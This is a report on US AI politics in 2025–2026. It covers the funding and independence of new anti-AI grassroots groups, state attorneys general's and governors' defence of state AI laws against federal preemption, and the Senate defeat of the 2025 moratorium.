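Humans First, the best known of the grassroots AI groups that appeared in 2026, depended on the Center for AI Safety when it began but now seems to make its own decisions. The Center had taken millions of dollars from effective altruism's largest funder. Opponents therefore call Humans First astroturf, meaning a campaign that poses as grassroots while hiding who runs or funds it. Some of the other new groups are harder to judge because they don't name their donors.

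### How Humans First began

Joe Allen, the former War Room editor, says he started planning the group in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center. Transformer reports that Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, said the Center had incubated the group and lent it money, which the group would repay after raising funds from donors.

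Humans First launched publicly in March with a left wing led by Alex McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer. Kremer had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

That month the group held a meeting about AI in a Manhattan church, and close to 75 people came. Its main demand was that politicians refuse money from 11 AI companies and their biggest investors. Spitfire News reported that the list included Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, so this would be a strange demand for a group acting as a front for him.

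### The astroturf charge

Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay attacking Humans First by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier. Sacks's post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

Schachtel argues that conservatives distrust EA because its donors are progressives from the San Francisco Bay Area, so the movement needed an organisation that seemed to come from outside it. In his account, the Center's staff built one, recruited Allen to make it credible on the right, and left their own names off its website. He thinks the real aim is to control what AI systems may say.

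Schachtel is right about who founded the group, but his account of who was using whom is less convincing. Allen had published his book against transhumanism in 2023 and was already summing up his beliefs as "Humans First" in May 2025. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC News. Schachtel also concedes that Steve Bannon's and Glenn Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine.

The essay also doesn't quote any Humans First proposal to restrict political speech. The group supported a Florida bill that would stop children from opening companion-chatbot accounts without a parent's permission. Critics have reasonable worries about age checks and privacy, but the bill wouldn't censor conservatives.

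If Schachtel describes the website correctly, a visitor would not have learned that an AI safety organisation had set up Humans First. But when a Spitfire News reporter asked about funding, an organiser told her about the Center.

In April Humans First announced that Kremer would become its chair and that it would organise only conservatives. Its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. Kremer said in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways". In Transformer's assessment, the accusations about EA also played a significant part in the split, since Trump listened to several of the accusers.

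In April, Schachtel wrote in The Dossier that the end of the group's bipartisanship vindicated him, though in March he had treated that bipartisanship as a disguise. If both confirm his charge, the politics of the people a group recruits can't settle it, and the group's funding is better evidence.

### How much EA money is involved?

Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and that she had not heard of EA until 2026. She also says Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years. The available figures broadly support her, although they differ on how much the Center received from Open Philanthropy, which distributes most of his giving:

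- Transformer gives more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024.
- The Dossier gives more than $12 million, without listing the grants.
- The two grants in Longterm Wiki's records add up to about $7 million.

These figures can all be right. The two grants are evidently only part of the total. Transformer's lower total may leave out the $1.87 million "exit grant", since adding it gives about $12.4 million.

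The exit grant, made in October 2023, covered about a year, so the Center had probably spent it by the end of 2024, a year before Humans First existed. The Center also wrote on X, in response to Schachtel, that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". But it did not respond when Transformer asked for comment, and it is unclear where it got the money for the loan.

In August Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan and planned to raise the money over the next several months. If the Center forgives the debt instead, the loan will have become a donation. Kremer declined to say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. The Center would have little influence if the loan was small and the group had many donors, but Kremer would find it hard to defy the Center if the loan paid for most of the group's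 work.

### Who decides what Humans First wants?

In May, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. AI safety advocates want a similar policy.

By September the group was campaigning mainly about data centres. On a national bus tour, it demanded local control over where developers build them, protection for electricity customers, and an end to the use of eminent domain (the government's power to take private land for compensation) to benefit technology companies, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026). The bus travelled more than 8,000 miles and finished outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco, Al Bayan reports. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*,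 Talcott (2026) expected the tour to cause problems for Republican candidates in tight races.

Kylie Jane Kremer, an adviser to the group, said in Fox 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County* that it had started in AI safety and was "not even anti-data center". So the tour may be one of the "side roads" that John Sherman recommends. But none of those three demands would make a frontier model safer. If the Center were still directing the group, the campaign would probably still focus on the May letter. Humans First also hired six advisers and employees after April, many of whom had worked in Trump's campaigns or administration.

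The people at its protests are even more independent. In July Humans First held a national day of protest by inviting local groups to sign up. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 residents who were already fighting a data centre took part. The protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, said some progressives had written to her because they worried about the group's conservatism, but she did not mention EA. Kremer's involvement may free a campaign from the stigma of EA, but it also brings the stigma of her part in the rally of 6 January.

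Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) calls Humans First's claim to be conservative a lie. The article cites a Fox News review that found that an Illinois Green Party chapter had organised one of the July protests and that few people came to five others. Any local group could sign up, so the Greens' involvement shows who opposed data centres near Chicago but is little evidence of who runs Humans First. It does weaken the group's claim to speak for Trump's base.

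### The accusers' own interests

Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI and does not disclose its donors. He is a participant in the dispute, though he may be right about Humans First. Townhall's article about a hidden network reproduces posts from the Innovation Council without mentioning who funds the council.

The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, has put EA's spending at $5.9 billion over six years. This is a poor guide to spending on AI advocacy because, according to the Washington Examiner, it covers left-of-centre political causes and nonprofit grants as well as lobbying. Open Philanthropy has granted over $4 billion to all causes since 2014, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt put funding for work on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion. Most of the $5.9 billion therefore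 probably went to other causes. The Examiner does not explain whose spending Bull Moose counted, or whether it counted money twice when one nonprofit passed it to another.

Transformer, which supplies much of the detail about Humans First, also has a funding tie to EA. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), as it discloses in its article on Kremer. It still reported the unpaid loan and has criticised Public First Action's secrecy.

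### Humans in Control and Irreplaceable

Humans in Control keeps its volunteers much closer to the aims of AI safety. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and in August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, became executive director. The group wants to make AI safeguards an important issue in the 2028 presidential election. In the longer term, it wants an international agreement that bans developing superintelligence without strong evidence that people can control it.

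In its announcement, Humans in Control acknowledges that volunteers might campaign for policies that do nothing about the risks it cares about. It tries to prevent this through training, community agreements and a set of core messages. This reduces the chance of a shift like the one Humans First made towards data centres, but it also gives volunteers less say in what they campaign for.

The group posted its announcement on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, hoping to find volunteers and donors. It accepts gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. The announcement names no donors, so readers can't tell how much money comes from effective altruists.

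Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August, has a clearer connection to the Center. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article in the cryptocurrency outlet Protos, reports that Ornstein works for both groups and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated at the Center. Protos found no donors listed on Irreplaceable's website. The group calls for public control over AI, a share of its benefits and a slowdown. It may be the progressive half of Humans First under a new name.

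Protos also reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week and quotes a sceptic who calls this astroturfing. But paying organisers doesn't make a movement fake, since unions and election campaigns do it too. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners for a protest on 20 October. They include Humans in Control, but also National Nurses United and Public Citizen, which have their own members and campaigned on other issues long before AI.

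### The Future of Life Institute's new allies

The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, has recruited existing organisations. Max Tegmark, another co-founder, invited religious, labour and political leaders to help write principles for AI. They worked on the text in several workshops and finished it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026), the institute's own announcement. The groups behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

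Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it. She told The Verge that the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The union already had its own guidelines for AI in schools. It also has its own members and income, which it would keep if it ended the partnership.

The institute's influence comes from choosing whom to invite and starting the discussion. The co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, include Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the institute, and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, so the institute is not the only organisation behind the coalition.

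Money matters more in the institute's advertising. In early 2026 it spent $8 million on a campaign, Protect What's Human, with advertisements about children and work. Combs (2026) reports in *'Protect what's human'* that Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign. Garcia was already a well-known advocate, so the institute gave her a larger audience for her existing cause.

### Paid and trained creators

AI safety groups also pay online video creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, one video that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

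Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a ControlAI-sponsored episode of his show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Green says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, so the payment brought attention to the subject without securing his agreement. But sponsorship can still distort viewers' sense of what creators care about, because it leads creators to cover a subject more often than they otherwise would.

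The Frame Fellowship makes this influence explicit by requiring that 60% of a fellow's content during the programme be about AI's effects on society, though fellows can meet the quota with videos about jobs instead of extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly discusses AI and work. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. An AI safety researcher would struggle to reach this audience directly.

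### Five tests of independence

Nobody can measure independence with one number, but five questions make the disputes easier to settle.

- **Who founded it?** The founders choose the first staff and plans, but their influence fades if others replace them.
- **Who pays?** A donor's share of the budget matters more than the donor's name. A group that would close without one donor has reason to please that donor.
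- **Who sets its asks?** The best evidence is a case in which the group demanded something its funders did not want, or refused something they did.
- **Does it disclose its ties?** It should do so on its website, before a reporter asks.
- **Would its members act without it?** They probably would if they were campaigning before it arrived.

| Messenger | Founder | Money | Who sets the asks | Disclosure | Would members act anyway? |
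|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First | Two Center for AI Safety staff | Loan from the Center; other donors unknown | Apparently Kremer's team | Admits the loan but not its size | Some local protesters already had |
| Humans in Control | Vael Gates | Unnamed donors | Mainly its staff | Publishes gift rules, names no donors in its announcement | Too early to tell |
| Irreplaceable | Reportedly came out of the Center | Unnamed donors | Unclear | Names no donors on its website | Its larger partners would |
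| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers | Mainly members' dues | The union | Files public accounts | Yes |
| Sponsored creators | Themselves | Sponsors and their own income | Sponsors influence the topic, creators choose their opinions | Varies | Probably, but with less about AI |

The teachers' union is the most independent because it existed before the campaign and doesn't need the campaign's money. A new group can't change who founded it, but it can publish a list of its donors and loans.

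### How a hidden tie strengthens the stigma

Since Politico's 2023 story about the Horizon fellows, critics have accused EA of working through people whose connection to it is not obvious. A conservative with no EA tie who wants limits on AI is evidence against that accusation. But if a speaker turns out to have a hidden tie, the accusation looks correct. The audience then has reason to doubt the speaker's honesty as well as the policy, so such a speaker can do more damage than an open effective altruist.

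The suspicion also falls on people nobody is paying. The Bull Moose Project describes a "consistent" pattern in which the movement hires Republicans to look bipartisan. Anyone who believes that will wonder who is paying the next Republican who expresses concern about AI.

Opponents can't claim to expose a donor whom the group has already named, though disclosure won't stop the attacks and may put off some supporters at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Coefficient Giving among its donors and still makes its case to Congress.

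It is hard to say how much the dispute has hurt Humans First. One person familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group has "any access, visibility, or influence" at the White House, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). The group's origins may be part of the reason. But Humans First also campaigns against data centres, which Trump wants companies to build faster, so the White House might have shut it out anyway.

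## Why did attorneys general and governors defend state AI laws?

State attorneys general and governors defended state AI laws mainly to keep their power to protect residents from harms they had already seen, such as chatbots that endanger children, scams, and faked images of real people. They rarely mentioned catastrophic risk, but while they held off federal preemption, California and New York passed frontier AI laws that most of these officials had never asked for.

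### What preemption would take away

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, elected by voters in most states. Attorneys general can investigate companies under consumer-protection law and sue them for deceiving or endangering residents, without waiting for a victim to go to court. Governors sign or veto bills and run the agencies that carry them out. Both offices depend on state law, which a valid federal law overrides where the two conflict.

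The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions. It contained no federal rules to replace those laws.

Attorneys general already knew that companies can use a federal law to resist state lawsuits. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post, and social media companies used it as a defence when states sued them for harming teenagers' mental health. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, reminded congressional leaders of this in a letter in late 2025 because he feared a broad moratorium would give AI companies similar immunity.

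### What the officials said

State officials sent at least seven large joint letters about AI between May 2025 and June 2026. The counts of attorneys general come from Inside Privacy (40), the National Association of Attorneys General (36), its 2025 *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (44), and PYMNTS's 2025 *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (42). The counts include territories and the District of Columbia, so the 36 attorneys general represent 32 states.

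| Date | Signatories | Sent to | Main harms named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 attorneys general | Congress | Explicit AI images, deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls |
| 3 June 2025 | 260 legislators from all 50 states | Congress | Online threats to young people, scams against older people, threats to workers and artists |
| 27 June 2025 | 17 Republican governors | Republican leaders in Congress | Sexual images of real people, stolen likenesses, chatbots that pass as human |
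| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Sexual conversations with children |
| 25 November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | Congress | Scams, delusional outputs, inappropriate conversations with children |
| 9 December 2025 | 42 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Flattering and delusional outputs, linked to suicides and a murder |
| 16 June 2026 | 203 legislators from 42 states | Congress | Harm to children, theft of artists' work, data centres, loss of privacy, cyber risks |

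None of these groups cited catastrophic risk in its case. In May 2025 the attorneys general defended "reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms" (StateScoop, *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*), and known harms don't include a catastrophe that has not happened. In August they told the companies that AI's potential harms "dwarf the impact of social media" (404 Media, 2025), but they were referring to harms to children.

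The legislators who wrote in June 2026 probably left out the danger of losing control of AI on purpose. The closest their letter comes is a mention of "new cyber risks" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Its signatories include Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had proposed one, and both could have explained the danger. But the letter had to rest on reasons that all 203 signatories, from two parties, could accept.

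The demands in the December 2025 letter came closest to those of AI safety. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the attorneys general wanted companies to test their chatbots thoroughly, have procedures for recalling them, and warn customers clearly. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. Procedures for recalling a chatbot that feeds users' delusions could also be used to withdraw a model that helps to build a weapon.

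### Why they wrote

Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, organised the Republican governors' letter against the moratorium. She had been Trump's press secretary, and the moratorium was part of his main tax and spending bill, so she presented the letter as support for him. The governors praised the bill, then asked Congress to remove one small portion of it, the moratorium. After the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, Sanders called the result a win for Trump's bill (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

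Her stated reason was federalism, the principle that states should govern themselves in most matters. The governors had practical reasons too. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that many Republican states had passed AI laws and did not want them struck down. Arkansas had just banned sexually explicit AI images of real people. Tennessee, whose governor also signed, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

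Of all the officials' arguments, federalism helped AI safety the most, because it could be used to defend more than laws about children. If states have a right to regulate AI, California may write rules for frontier developers even if the governor of Arkansas dislikes them.

Governor Spencer Cox of Utah also signed Sanders's letter. He had campaigned for years against social media companies over their effects on children, and in 2023 he signed some of the first state laws restricting minors' accounts. Many officials regretted how slowly governments had acted against those companies, and the attorneys general wrote in August 2025 that they had learned from it.

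Ron DeSantis did not sign in June. By November the White House was campaigning openly for preemption, and DeSantis, Sanders and Cox were among the Republican governors who criticised it, as Raga Justin reported for Bloomberg Government. Much like the populists around Steve Bannon, DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech and complained about censorship, apps that prey on children, and data centres' use of power and water. Byron Donalds, who ran to succeed DeSantis, also came to support state rules, even though the AI industry had backed him.

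Weiser, by contrast, supported state AI regulation as a stopgap until Congress had something better to offer, not as a matter of principle. He had met parents whose children died after using social media and chatbots, and he wanted somebody to act. Ideally, he wrote, Congress would pass a strong law that overrode state rules in most areas and let attorneys general enforce it. He also criticised Colorado's own AI Act, which aimed to stop algorithms from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, for the costs it put on employers.

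Ambition surely played some part. Weiser was running for governor in 2025, and so was Alan Wilson of South Carolina, one of the four attorneys general who led the August letter. "We're not going to let Silicon Valley use our kids as lab rats," Wilson said in the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs demanding Big Tech end predatory* (2025). But Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, another of the four, argued much the same thing, and he never faces voters because his state's Supreme Court appoints the attorney general. The three Republican governors who spoke out in November also took a risk by opposing something Trump was publicly demanding.

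The attorneys general seem to have been more united on protecting children than on protecting their own powers. Their two letters to AI companies drew 44 and 42 signatures, and 45 of them wrote to Congress about children's online safety in November 2026. Their two letters against preemption drew 40 and 36. The differences are small, and some attorneys general may have had other reasons for not signing.

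### The case for a single national rule

Technology companies argue that they can't follow dozens of different rulebooks. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave the example of state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers also expected conflicting rules to hurt small companies most.

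The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills introduced. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, so it is weak evidence. The complaint about conflicting rules is better founded, and Weiser shares it. However, it supports replacing state laws with a national one, and the moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating a national one.

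### The executive order

In November 2025, within five months of the Senate vote, Republican leaders again sought to preempt state AI laws, this time looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the plan, and Congress left preemption out of the bill.

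Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. He did not ask them to spare laws on catastrophic risk.

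An executive order directs federal agencies, so it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried to establish such a conflict by proposing a policy statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's.

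No court had settled the matter by the end of November 2026. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state rewrote the law before any judge ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It relies on notifying people when companies use AI, and Butler's group says it drops many of the original's testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the rewrite, but Weiser had been asking for one since before Trump's order.

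Elsewhere, states were regulating AI more six months after Trump signed the order than before it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

### Congress turns to frontier AI

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models, while letting states regulate models already in use. Laws on frontier AI would have been among the most exposed because they put duties on developers. The 203 legislators who objected wrote about copyright, discrimination, privacy and models trained on images of child abuse rather than those laws.

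Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the narrower Frontier Act, which applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from putting new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws such as fraud laws.

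This bill would address most of the officials' complaints from 2025. It would take from the states further power over the subjects of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. In return, Congress would regulate the same developers itself.

On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and courts would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. The idea may do better in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will also hold 30 governorships and have won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The attorneys general of Georgia, Iowa and Texas had not signed the November 2025 letter.

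### What the officials owed to AI safety groups

State legislators relied heavily on AI safety groups for their two letters to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has a funding tie to EA, organized both, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition helped with the first (*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*). Of the 260 legislators who signed the first letter in 2025, 51 signed the second in 2026.

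The legislators still had their own reasons. Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who led the first letter with South Dakota Democrat Liz Larson, lost his 17-year-old son to suicide in 2022 after a blackmailer targeted the boy on Instagram. Guffey already believed that technology companies endanger children, and the advocacy groups recruited 259 co-signers for his letter.

There is no comparable sign that AI safety groups organised the attorneys general or the governors. Attorneys general have their own lawyers and a national association that circulates letters for signature, and the Republican Governors Association published Sanders's letter. When Americans for Responsible Innovation announced the first legislators' letter, it mentioned the letter from the 40 attorneys general but claimed no part in it (MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). Advocates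 may still have lobbied the officials privately.

### What their defence protected

SB 53 was still a bill when the U.S. Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents, about a week after Trump's order in December. Under the moratorium, neither state could have enforced its law. The officials who opposed it therefore did more for frontier AI regulation than many people who campaign for such regulation, though Scott Wiener and Bores still had to write the bills and get them passed.

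But few of these officials are committed to state laws on catastrophic risk. In November 2026 the National Governors Association recommended that the federal government oversee national and international risks, and that states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Even Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

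They have a reasonable argument, since a dangerous model developed in California can harm people in Utah, whose legislators have little power over its developer. AI safety advocates would benefit from the trade if Congress set rules at least as strict as California's. If Congress set weaker rules but left in place the state laws on children, deepfakes and fraud, the advocates could not count on the governors to object.

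## Who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in the Senate?

The moratorium lost its majority when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, backed out of a compromise on 30 June 2025, about a day after agreeing to it. Populists, child-safety groups, state officials, musicians, Democrats and AI safety organisations had all opposed the measure, and each can claim some credit, though few of them were trying to reduce catastrophic risk. Defeating the moratorium was much harder than the 99–1 vote that followed suggests.

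### How the moratorium got into a tax bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a pause on state AI laws in May 2024. One technology lobbyist said in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then pushed hardest for it, and that larger companies also wanted it but worried about looking greedy. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts.

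The ten-year moratorium covered "any law or regulation regulating" AI or automated decision systems, according to Hayden Field's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (2025). The House passed the bill containing it by one vote. Two weeks later, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill and would have voted no if she had.

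Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd Rule, every provision in such a bill must be mainly about the budget. An outright ban on enforcing state AI laws was not, so Cruz turned it into a condition for receiving federal money. He first proposed denying states that regulated AI money from a $42 billion broadband programme, then narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

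On the weekend of 21–22 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the rewritten moratorium complied with them. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who now lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that he had "never seen that before" in two decades on Capitol Hill. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the wording still put the whole $42 billion at risk. The parliamentarian reopened her decision on 26 June, and Cruz revised the text to make clear that a state would endanger its share of the larger programme only if it took some of the new money.

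Under that revision, states could keep their laws by refusing the money, but poorer states would have found it harder to refuse. Obsolete calculates that Montana's broadband allocation equals 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York's. Supporters often presented the moratorium as protection against rules from California and New York, which were among the states best able to ignore it.

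### The compromise and its collapse

Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47. A tied vote would have left the moratorium in the bill, so its opponents needed all the Democrats and four Republicans to remove it. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republicans as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. To keep it in the bill, Cruz had to win back at least one of them.

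Blackburn is the obvious person to credit with defeating the moratorium, but Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered-down state AI pause* (2025) reported on 26 June that she had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause. The pause would have exempted existing state AI laws, personal-injury and similar lawsuits, and rules on children's online safety.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing laws on child safety and on people's rights to their own name, image and voice. Blackburn also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico.

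However, the exemptions protected a state law only if it didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers from the Institute for Law and AI, concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably lose their protection. Based on the placement of a comma, they thought the condition applied to every law on the list. Their example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets performers stop AI imitations of their voices. Nearly all of the act's burden falls on AI companies, so a court could easily find it disproportionate.

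Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that other readings were possible, and R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal as simply naming more kinds of exempt law. But under Arnold and Bullock's reading of the wider text, any company facing a state AI law could sue to block it, so Tennessee would have had to defend its law in court even if it eventually won.

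The deal fell apart the next day. Most of the times below come from Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Nguyen heard from the moratorium's supporters during the day and from Bannon and Davis afterwards.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 29 June, 9:55 pm | Arnold and Bullock publish their analysis |
| Monday 30 June, 8 am | Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, asks Steve Bannon for an hour of War Room to attack the deal |
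| Monday morning, after Davis's appearance | Bannon speaks to Blackburn and offers his audience's support |
| During Monday | More than 130 organisations reject the deal; Cantwell and Ed Markey file an amendment to remove the moratorium |
| About 2 pm | Technology lobbyists hear that Blackburn may turn against the deal |
| About 6 pm | Bannon announces on air that she has |
| 8 pm | Blackburn confirms it |
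| 9 pm | She files her own amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell |
| Tuesday 1 July, after 4 am | The Senate adopts it by 99 votes to 1 |

Blackburn said in a statement that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it stopped states from acting. The Senate then passed the tax bill without the moratorium, 51–50, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

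### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, after telling the Senate that his deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the moratorium's loudest supporters, said that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote because it would reunite the party before the vote on the tax bill, and nobody would mistake it for a count of the senators who actually opposed the moratorium. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who strongly opposed the moratorium, quotes Chilson in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* and believes him.

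The senators' earlier comments support Chilson's view that the defeat was narrow, though his side lost and has an incentive to say so. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reports that on 26 June Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she was "more interested in the moratorium" than in states' rights on this issue. Chuck Grassley of Iowa was leaning the same way. Five days later both voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep it, doesn't seem to have been defending it. He opposed the whole tax bill, and Mowshowitz says he was voting against every amendment on principle.

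A more realistic count of the votes against the moratorium is 51 to 53. The Democrats had 50 votes with Blackburn, Hawley and Paul, and Susan Collins of Maine made it 51 when she backed Blackburn's amendment. The Congressional Record lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as another cosponsor, and Johnson had opposed the moratorium for weeks. Counting both gives 53.

This count also explains why Blackburn's withdrawal mattered more than one vote normally would. Lindsey Graham told Privacy Daily that he was waiting to see whether she and Cruz could settle their copyright disagreement. Lummis said she would probably stay with Cruz if he was right that the ELVIS Act was safe. When Blackburn said the language was unacceptable, Graham and Lummis lost their main reason to think the problem was solved.

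The lopsided vote still had some practical value, because restoring the moratorium would have been awkward after 52 Republicans had voted to remove it. Obsolete reported that opponents feared John Thune, the Republican leader, would put it back through a "wraparound amendment", a late package of the majority's priorities. The House was a weaker safeguard. Greene had promised to vote against any version containing the moratorium, but the final bill passed there by 218 to 214, so defeating it would have required at least one more Republican to switch sides with her.

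### Who deserves the credit?

Bannon and Davis have the most dramatic claim to credit. Bannon knew about Blackburn's decision two hours before she announced it, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported the deal. But Blackburn's office denies that he persuaded her. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Even if that is accurate, it averages 90 contacts per senator, which is not a lot in the week of a major tax bill.

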